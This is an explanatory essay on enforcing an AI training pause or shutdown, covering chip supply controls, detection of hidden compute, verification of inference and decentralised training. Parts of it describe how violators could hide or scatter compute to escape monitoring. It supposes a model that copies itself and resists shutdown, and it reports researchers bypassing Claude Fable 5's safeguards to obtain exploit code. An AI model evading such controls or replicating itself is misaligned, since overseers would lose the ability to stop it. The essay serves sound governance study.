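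The simplest option is to remove most of the arithmetic units. To produce one token, a chip reads billions of weights from memory but does only a little arithmetic with each. When chips served two large open models at the speeds users expect, their arithmetic units were busy only 6 to 11% of the time, according to *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026). *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) also gives a single-digit percentage. A chip with a tenth of the arithmetic units and the same memory could therefore generate text almost as fast, but training would take about ten times as many chips. It would also read long prompts more slowly, because that takes a lot of arithmetic.

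Designers could also leave out most of the fast connections between chips. Training needs these connections to make tens of thousands of chips work as one system, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, but inference needs them only among the few chips that hold one copy of a large model.

Both changes make training more expensive but not impossible. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under American export limits. It has roughly 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance and more memory bandwidth, so someone could in principle do the same training with seven times as many H20s as H100s. A chip that cannot be used for training needs a more drastic design, with the model's weights built permanently into the silicon.

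Taalas, a company in Toronto, already makes a chip that can run only one model. The chip, called the HC1, holds Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. According to *Hardwired*, it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. It needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, and TSMC makes it with an older process. Governments could therefore sharply cut the supply of both without stopping production of this type of chip. China could make such chips too. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a similar design by Chinese academic researchers and the chip company Cambricon.

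Size is the main obstacle to hardwiring a frontier model. The HC1 is close to the largest chip a factory can print, and it holds 8 billion parameters. At the same density, Kimi K3 would need about 350 chips. Denser manufacturing would reduce the number, but nobody has yet shown that hardwiring a model this large is practical.

Hardwired chips also face a commercial obstacle, which a pause would remove. Such a chip is a poor investment today because a better model supersedes the one built into it within months. If frontier development stopped, the chip would stay useful for years. Companies that had bought billions of dollars' worth of these chips would then have a reason to oppose ending the pause, since new models would make their hardware obsolete.

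A less extreme design fixes the model's architecture but lets the owner load new weights. *Exstill* (2026) describes such a chip, for which a new model of the same architecture "is a training run rather than a new chip". This flexibility appeals to buyers but makes regulation harder, because a violator who trained a forbidden model elsewhere could run it on permitted hardware. Holliday, a philosopher and co-author of the working paper, says that inference-only chips could accept only approved models, but someone would then have to protect the approval system against tampering for a decade.

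None of these designs rules out all further improvement. The HC1 has a small rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task. People can also make inference hardware do some training. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a system that trains adapters for small models on the AI chips in Android phones, running overnight and pausing when the battery gets too hot. This is many orders of magnitude smaller than training a frontier model, but it shows that a chip's intended use doesn't reliably indicate what a determined programmer can do with it.

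Plentiful inference could also raise capability without new training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained below a compute threshold can reach frontier-level results if it makes many attempts at a problem, reasons at length or works within a larger system of agents. A hardwired pause would make all three methods cheaper. However, the approved model's abilities limit this effect, and regulators would have years to study a model that no longer changes. They would still need to choose that model carefully, allowing for what thousands of fast copies could do together.

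### Whether ten years is plausible

Suppose that with present methods a dangerous model would take ten times Astra's training compute. If methods improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, the requirement falls 110-fold in ten years, and a violator would then need about 3,500 H100s running for a year. If methods improve threefold a year, seven H100s would be enough. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if efficiency improves about as slowly as the lowest published estimates, and if inspectors can find clusters of a few thousand chips.

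The hardwired pause would help with both. A violator could not easily replace hidden chips that failed, so secret capacity would tend to shrink. Researchers would also have fewer chips for testing new methods, though access to scientific preserves might offset this. If efficiency improved faster, the plan would need the same kind of research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose.

The working paper covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing. Holliday told Nautilus that the United States could pause alone for a time, which might interest China in joining, but that the full ten years would require both. In late 2026, the two countries did not both want to pause. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, saying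 that America must stay ahead of China.

### American export controls as a test

The United States has tried since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from China, so its experience shows how well governments can use the supply chain against a country that resists. Its early rules focused on chips suited to training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticized these rules for leaving China with steady access to hardware for inference. The hardwired pause would deliberately aim for roughly that outcome, but the H20 could still train models.

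The controls have also changed with American policy. In 2026 the government allowed sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip still well suited to large-scale training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites estimates by some researchers that Chinese buyers could get almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that Nvidia would restart H200 production for China.

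The size of the American lead in AI computing power depends heavily on export policy. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled chips. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newer chips, the ratio would fall below four, and if all American companies could sell comparable chips, China might acquire slightly more than the United States. Export controls can therefore restrict the supply of computing power, but one government can lift them whenever it prefers the revenue or wants to make a diplomatic concession. An agreement that could be changed only with the consent of several governments would be less vulnerable to such reversals.

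Evasion has taken at least two forms. Smugglers move chips through other countries, and Zvi noted in *AI #161 Part 2* that American authorities had caught a major smuggling operation. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres and used them over the internet, without importing anything. Knowing where a chip is reveals little about who is using it, so tracking deliveries is not enough to enforce a pause without also checking customers or workloads.

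On 19 November 2026 a new American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources. If that is right, restricting chips can slow a leading developer considerably even without its government's cooperation. But the estimate is for a complete loss of access, and smuggling and Chinese chips would partly offset that loss. Even a doubling of the time between releases would be far from a pause in development.

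Export controls mostly affect who gets chips, not how many the world makes. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, explains that older chips such as the H200 compete with newer ones for the same limited manufacturing capacity, so an order from China can leave an American customer with fewer chips. Parekh expects the opposite effect from the November rule, which may free chips for Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term. Such controls can hold back China while speeding up frontier development. A pause would have to limit total chip production, which would require the United States to restrict its own most valuable companies.

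A joint pause would be easier to enforce than export controls in one respect, because Chinese officials would be policing Chinese companies instead of tolerating or helping evasion. But if factories stopped making training-capable chips, the remaining ones would become scarcer and smugglers could charge more for them, which would make enforcement harder.

### Chips that already exist

Controlling the factories does nothing about chips that have already left them. One per cent of estimated American production for 2026 is about 69,000 B300s, or 160,000 H100-equivalents. That would be more than enough for another Astra run if a single violator held them. A register that covers 99% of chips could therefore still miss a dangerous number, though the missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners.

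Eichengreen and colleagues accept that a pause might fail without a sufficiently comprehensive census of AI chips, but they argue that the chips are expensive and leave records when companies make them, sell them and deduct them from their taxes. They also argue that hiding chips would not be enough. To go significantly beyond Astra, a violator would have to use hundreds of thousands of them for months or years while convincing the world that they were doing something else, such as profitable inference. These arguments are persuasive for the early years of a pause but weaken as training becomes more efficient.

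### If China builds its own supply chain

Four years of export controls have given China a strong reason to make its own chips, and critics say that further pressure will only speed up that effort. So far the results are modest. Feith notes that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had been on the market for about three months when he wrote, still lags behind the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. He thinks Nvidia's lead over Huawei could widen to 17 times by 2027.

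Chinese chips are more competitive for inference than for training, because inference depends less on arithmetic speed. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds growing interest in running models on Chinese chips, although American chips still perform better. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* adds that a country with cheap electricity can run inefficient chips profitably. This calculation leaves out the cost of the chips, but it is a reason to expect demand for Chinese chips even while their quality lags. That demand would pay for factories that could later make better training chips.

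Fithian concedes that the United States or China could build a complete chip supply chain if it was determined to do so openly. Other countries could slow it down a lot, but imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. He thinks a supply chain would be very hard to build in secret if both countries' intelligence services were looking for it. This seems better supported than his claims about finding individual chips, because a factory for advanced chips is a large building that needs specialised machines, a steady supply of materials and thousands of skilled workers. A domestic supply chain is therefore a danger to the hardwired pause mainly if China never joins or later leaves.

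### The economic cost

A halt to the production of training-capable chips would hurt some of the world's most valuable companies. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected the company's two latest chip families to bring in at least $1 trillion in sales through 2027, according to the Institute for Progress. Anthropic alone had entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate from The Information cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Much of that money is committed for years ahead, by investors who expected stronger models. *Who Can Say No?* concludes that investors will not let the companies slow down.

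The hardwired pause proposal counters that the economy would keep the benefits of existing models. Users could still buy as much inference as they wanted, probably at falling prices, and chipmakers would have a new product to sell. TSMC and the memory companies might lose relatively little if demand for inference grew fast enough. Laboratories could spend less on training and earn more from each model, because no newer one would replace it. But in the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues warn that existing developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevented them from exploiting their position.

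This addresses the fear of an economic collapse better than it addresses investors' losses. Hardwired chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would make some of the recent factories that supply them redundant, and Nvidia's advantage in linking many chips together would lose much of its value. Shareholders would also lose the profits they expected from models that nobody would build. Scher and colleagues do not dispute these losses but think the risk of extinction outweighs them. A government that thinks extinction is unlikely would have little reason to accept them, no matter how well it could control the factories.

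## Finding hidden and scattered computing power

Controls on factories would track new chips, but millions of older chips would still be running existing models during a pause. Inspectors would have to check what those chips were doing and find any that their owners had not declared. Anyone who expects violators to become too many and too small to find is predicting that the inspectors would fail.

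Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that every group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. Each of their three jobs has its own test of success: no monitored facility breaks the rules, every new chip goes to a monitored facility, and no facility large enough to matter remains unknown. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by job and found that these focus mainly on facilities already being monitored. The search for hidden facilities gets less attention, although it is the job most likely to fail.

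### Known chips and unknown ones

In a monitored facility, inspectors would have physical access to the chips, tamper-evident cameras, and sensors on the power supply and network. They could also rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this method would still work if a violation needed only 100 chips instead of 100,000, because inspectors would monitor every chip. It would be more expensive, since more facilities could then break the rules. It may also work less well for older chips without built-in security features, because inspectors would have to check those chips from outside.

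Tracking new chips is similarly robust. Inspectors can count chips as they leave a small number of factories, and governments can halt production if the count fails. If violations required fewer chips, it would be more worthwhile to steal chips in transit, and one day perhaps to build a secret factory. But such a factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that would use its chips, so the search for data centres would fail first.

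Inspectors looking for hidden computing power begin without a list of sites. As the compute needed for a violation falls, the facilities become harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and the number of buildings to check grows. If governments successfully tracked new chips, the hidden stock could not grow, so they would need one thorough search at the start of the agreement instead of having to keep searching. That search would have to cover everything that chip companies had sold in the preceding years.

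### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which can be traced to a particular company using public data. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that inspectors could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. This is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

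These figures are approximate. Their source, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, estimates computing power in H100-equivalents, mainly from chip companies' reported revenue, so the total is almost certainly not a count of physical chips. It records who owns chips but not where they are or who is using them. Its Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, some of which are probably counted under other owners. The data also stop at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Expected American production in 2026, about 16 million H100-equivalents, would nearly double the total.

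A million H100-equivalents is more than the largest known data centre holds (roughly 700,000, according to Epoch AI) and would be enough to repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra about 25 times in a year. However, a gap in public records is weak evidence of a secret data centre, because Epoch AI works from company statements and analysts' estimates. A government that had joined an agreement could also demand sales ledgers, customs declarations and tax returns, which would probably shrink the gap quickly in countries that cooperated.

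### What satellites can find

Inspectors can know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. Researchers have become good at using public evidence to locate chips at large sites. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, for example, describes a site with an estimated 88,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's analysts concluded that one building was operating because coloured streaks in a satellite image showed that its cooling-tower fans were turning. In November 2026 Epoch published a study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China, so this work can be done even in countries that don't welcome it.

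Koopmanschap and Barten credit Epoch AI with locating facilities that hold 15% of the world's frontier chips. The figure matches an earlier count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which found about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites, out of roughly 15 million worldwide. It comes from one research group that looked only for the biggest sites, so it is a poor guide to how much a full search would miss. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warned that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts, or about 100,000 H100s, could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

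Cooling equipment is what most clearly distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, and it becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
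| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, though factories and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. A site with 100 H100s is harder to pick out because millions of American businesses each use about as much power.

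The figure of 10,000 rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, so the evidence that satellites fail below 10 megawatts consists of four sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study does not establish the smallest size anyone could detect. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that public research does not reflect.

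Deliberate concealment, by contrast, increases the computing power that could go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They say they have not investigated concealment enough and are very uncertain about what it could achieve. If a dangerous model needs ten times Astra's compute and efficiency triples each year, raising the hidden capacity from 10,000 H100s to 100,000 would cut the time a pause could last from 3.4 years to about 15 months.

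People are the other main source of information. A large secret site needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, and a small one needs fewer of them. Combining sources helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent methods that each miss 30% of sites would together miss 9%. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation.

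### Telling training from inference

Declared data centres pose a different problem, because during a pause they would be full of chips doing permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could establish that none of this work was a large training run. They would locate the chips, set aside sites that could not support such a run, and ask each remaining operator for a log of what its chips had done. They would check the log by rerunning a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unverified chip time was too little for a forbidden run.

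A lower threshold makes this kind of check harder, even when every chip is in a known place, because the log must be more complete. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a month, about enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To rule out a run of 10²⁵, the operator must account for about 90% of that time. To rule out a run of 10²⁴, the level at which Scher and colleagues propose a ban, it must account for 99%, or 99.9% if the run could be spread over a year. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that monitoring would still work with a lower threshold depends partly on inspectors switching chips off as a last resort, which would deprive people of the models that a pause is supposed to leave in use.

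Inspectors could also infer what chips are doing without seeing the code, because training uses arithmetic units and connections much more heavily than inference does. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that programs using measurements such as power draw, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against an operator who wants to mislead them. Scher and Thiergart expect the programs to have difficulty against a government.

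The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, now an important part of post-training, a model produces many attempted answers, and the developer adjusts its weights according to which ones succeeded. Producing the answers is inference, and it takes more chip time than adjusting the weights, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In the INTELLECT-2 project, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those doing the training. A check designed to spot pre-training could easily miss reinforcement learning. That matters because post-training alone can improve a model, as it did with GLM-5.3. Inspectors would therefore need to see enough of the code and data to tell whether the answers were being used for training.

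A physical restriction would avoid some of these difficulties. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the far larger volume of data that chips normally exchange in training. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which would make the restriction less effective.

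### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related measures by how close they are to use, from those that governments could deploy now to those that exist only as ideas. Six of them show the general pattern:

| Measure | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are at a declared site | Usable now |
| Classifying work from power and network use | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
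| Timing a chip's replies to distant servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| Counters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic records of training | How a developer produced a given model | Needs research and development |
| Electronic approval of large runs by several governments | Whether all parties consented to a run | Speculative |

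The measures that would be most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a sealed-off mode that can prove what software it is running without revealing the data. Ansari notes that this does not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant counters, which would take another four years to become widespread enough. If work began now, they would not be common before the middle of 2032.

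Any such device could be defeated. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably break the protection on a few chips, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore thinks the hardware only has to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later, which is also the standard in nuclear inspections. A weakness that someone adds during design or manufacture is a more serious danger because it would affect every chip produced.

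Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, and included rapid progress in training methods, efficient training across many sites, and secret use of AI by armies and intelligence services. One scheme they describe would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. It would also need a shared data centre, inspected by both sides, to check records without revealing their contents.

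Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic. They agree that most methods need years of development, but think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon. The two groups differ mainly in what they expect governments to tolerate. Scher and Thiergart would make up for missing technology by letting foreign inspectors count chips, install cameras and stay on site. Harack and colleagues look for methods that a military would accept for its own data centres, and those don't exist yet.

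A pause that began in 2027 would therefore depend on intrusive inspections and on switching off whatever inspectors could not check. Better technology would make the pause cheaper and less intrusive over time. Scher and Thiergart think one version of a secure monitoring processor could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips, which would shorten the wait considerably. They also warn that rerunning jobs depends on a data centre both sides trust, which would be hard for two rivals to achieve.

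### Training spread over many sites

If a developer could divide a training run among many small facilities instead of using one large one, inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. Inspectors would have little difficulty finding the first kind, because the individual sites are still so large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each of which would be enormous. The second kind matters more for a pause because it shows how much training is possible without large sites.

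In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the model after every batch of examples. Over a home internet connection that would be hopelessly slow. Epoch AI calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it separately for many steps, perhaps hundreds. The sites then combine their changes and start again from the merged model. In its simplest form, the merger is

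θ_new = θ_old − r × average(θ_old − θ_site)

where θ_old is the set of weights from which all sites started, θ_site is what one site ended up with, and r sets how far the merged model moves. If r is 1, the new model is the plain average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous change, which improves the result. With 500 steps between mergers, the sites need to send only a five-hundredth as much data, and the model's performance suffers little.

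The copies drift apart between mergers, however, which wastes more compute as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If the same trend continued to 10,000 sites, the run would need six times as much compute as a centralised one to get the same result. Nobody has tested the method at near that scale.

Google is interested in the method as a way to keep very large training runs going through constant hardware failures, not as a way to evade inspectors. In ordinary training, one failure can halt the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which each group of chips continues at its own pace, while a central program merges updates from whichever groups have sent them. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, dividing them into eight groups raised the share of capacity doing useful work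 from 40% to 80%. The same resilience means that inspectors could no longer stop a run by finding and closing one site.

The largest published run of this type produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet. Anyone could take part. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports results competitive with centrally trained models such as Meta's 2023 LLaMA-2-70B. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra but almost half the limit above which the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would apply.

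Runs of this kind have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't assemble enough chips. The protein-simulation project Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing effort so far, could at its peak have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could go well beyond today's frontier, but no AI project has attracted nearly that much money.

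A pause would hold the frontier still, so internet projects growing 20-fold a year would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. They would be easy to find, though, because they recruit strangers in public, and an agreement that covered them could forbid the larger runs.

A secret project with its own chips would be a more serious problem. Rahman (2026) modelled one in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that a well-funded violator could exceed every proposed compute threshold using only sites too small to require registration. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, so the paper is partly a criticism of the institute's own plan.

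The conclusion is firmer for low thresholds than for high ones. Rahman extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. Efficiency also falls steeply with scale. In the largest case, scattered training with 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one trained centrally with a fifth of that compute. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP therefore looks much easier to evade by scattering chips than a limit near the present frontier.

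### Measures against scattered training

When a violator needs one large cluster, inspectors mainly worry about the largest site they might have missed. If training can be scattered, they have to worry about the total number of chips they have missed, which might be as high as a million on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Satellites are little help in finding scattered chips. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than looking for data centres.

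Rahman assessed six countermeasures and recommends the first four in this table. The ratings are judgements, not test results.

| Measure | Effect on companies and other groups | Effect on a state | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
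| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A registry is especially effective against scattered training, which wastes compute and so needs more chips than a centralised project would. Each extra chip is another that might be noticed as missing from the register. Servers could also check where chips are by sending them a coded message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance to the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. But many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and their locations could not be checked this way for as long as they remained in use.

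Scher and colleagues' draft requires registration of any cluster with more processing speed than 16 H100s. Rahman would add a memory limit, so that clusters with more memory than 16 H100s must also be registered, because memory determines how large a model a site can hold. The change would raise the cost of a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations and most servers would remain exempt.

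More sites mean more installers, technicians and landlords, and so more potential informants. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would reward people who report violations of chip export rules. Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training. Financial investigators could also look for organisations that buy many small lots of chips, as they already do for people who split up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. A training run can survive the loss of a site, so inspectors who found one site would do better to trace the others first and visit them all at once.

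How well the premise about small violators holds depends on the date. With present methods, training a model with ten times Astra's compute would take about 400,000 H100s running for a year, and more if they were scattered. Few organisations could buy that many without leaving records. If efficiency tripled each year, training the same model would take about 5,000 H100s after four years, too few for published methods to detect reliably. By then, a large company or a wealthy criminal group might be able to try it.

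Until then, inspectors are most likely to miss violations by a government. Rahman rates none of the six measures above medium against a state, partly because whistleblower programmes cannot easily reach people working on a foreign government's secret project. A state also controls the customs, tax and company records needed to search its territory, so other governments would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on whatever access the state had agreed to give their inspectors.

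## Shutting down models that already exist

A shutdown must keep everyone from running a finished model, and running one takes far less hardware than the large training runs a pause must prevent. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but that a single cluster of a few chips can run it.

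If inspectors found 99% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think exist, the missing 200,000 would probably belong to many owners, who would struggle to combine them for one large training run. But any 21 of them could run one copy of Kimi K3, so together they could run more than 9,000 copies. Inspectors would also have less time to act, because a large training run lasts weeks or months, while a downloaded model can start work as soon as someone loads it.

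*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an earlier paper by Barnett and two colleagues, distinguishes three activities that governments might need to be able to restrict: training, inference and post-training. A pause depends mostly on restricting training. A shutdown depends on restricting inference, and also post-training if people could use it to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one. How much control a government needs depends on whether it wants to withdraw a model from customers, stop the developer from using it, delete it, or prevent anyone in the world from running a copy.

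### From withdrawal to a worldwide ban

Withdrawing a hosted model from customers is the easy part of shutting it down. It requires cooperation from the developer and any cloud companies that resell the model, and anyone can check whether the model has been withdrawn by trying to use it. *Technical Requirements* finds no technological obstacle to controlling who has access.

Checking that the developer's own staff have stopped using the model is harder, because no customer would notice if they carried on. Inspectors would need access to data centres where the same chips might also be running permitted models. *The Closing Window* suggests that inspectors could either look for forbidden kinds of work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verify that the chips run only approved models. *Technical Requirements* rates inspections and controls on whole data centres as ready for use,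 but puts monitoring through software or chip features in its lowest category, for measures that lack even working prototypes. If the chips can't be monitored, governments could have them switched off. Stopping internal use is worth this effort because a model that could automate AI research might speed up progress a great deal without ever having a customer.

A developer can delete a model on its own, but it can't currently prove to a rival government that it has done so. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but watching engineers wipe a disk doesn't rule out a copy on another disk. As Barnett explains, the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers run the model on many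 chips at once and save versions during training. Even a tamper-proof log of every copy might not be enough, since someone could recover the weights from signals that leak out of the hardware, which would be much easier for a developer that wanted to keep a secret copy than for an outsider.

Deleting a model also destroys weights that investigators may need to find out what went wrong, and a developer that still had its data and chips could train the model again. Barnett's minimum response to a dangerous new model is therefore to monitor the developer's inference and watch for theft of the weights, though a thief might have copied them before monitoring began.

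Once copies of a model have left the developer, a ban on running it works only if everyone with suitable hardware cooperates or governments are willing to search for those who refuse. If only a small group had the weights, the authorities might prevent further spread, but they could not be sure that nobody had passed the weights on. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and eight are enough to run GLM-5.3, so a ban on a model of that size would have to cover much smaller machines than the agreement does. A ban on smaller models would have to cover home computers, and *Technical Requirements* gives monitoring consumer hardware its lowest rating for readiness. It gives the same rating to making future models run only on particular hardware and to training them so that nobody can adapt them to new dangerous tasks. Neither measure would affect weights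 that people have already downloaded.

An incomplete shutdown could still end most use of a model, because large companies serve most users and governments can regulate those companies. Whether that would be enough depends on the danger. Closing the commercial services would remove most of the harm if it came from millions of people using the model, but would achieve much less if one group could make a biological weapon with a single copy.

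The worst case would be a dangerous model that could obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people tried to stop it. Researchers have considered emergency measures that would disrupt electronics or communications over wide areas, with great harm to everyone else. Barnett warns that even those measures might fail, and concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training such models.

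### What governments could not undo

*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread over many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
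| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new approaches to AI, including heavier use of inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of an autonomous model |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern is plausible. Governments can change a policy, but nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm once it has spread. A reversible failure can also cause an irreversible one. States that refuse inspections this year could accept them next year, but by then someone might have trained a dangerous model. By Barnett's count, eight of the other 14 developments could lead directly to such a model.

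He also argues that governments will not see a clear point of no return before they pass it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training, or how to measure whether a model could build a dangerous successor without help. He therefore recommends acting early. That reasoning applies at any date, so governments can't use it to decide when to stop AI development, but most of what he wants now is preparation, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. Because of the same uncertainty, people who say it is already too late can't show that the point has passed.

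Barnett's plan permits inference on existing models because he assumes that they are not catastrophically dangerous. He defines that term broadly, to include models that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful system and models that someone could modify to do so. METR has since found that AI assistance probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which makes his assumption less secure.

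### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading model from customers worldwide. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

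The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not American users. Because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models would stay available.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which drew on a copy of the letter. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

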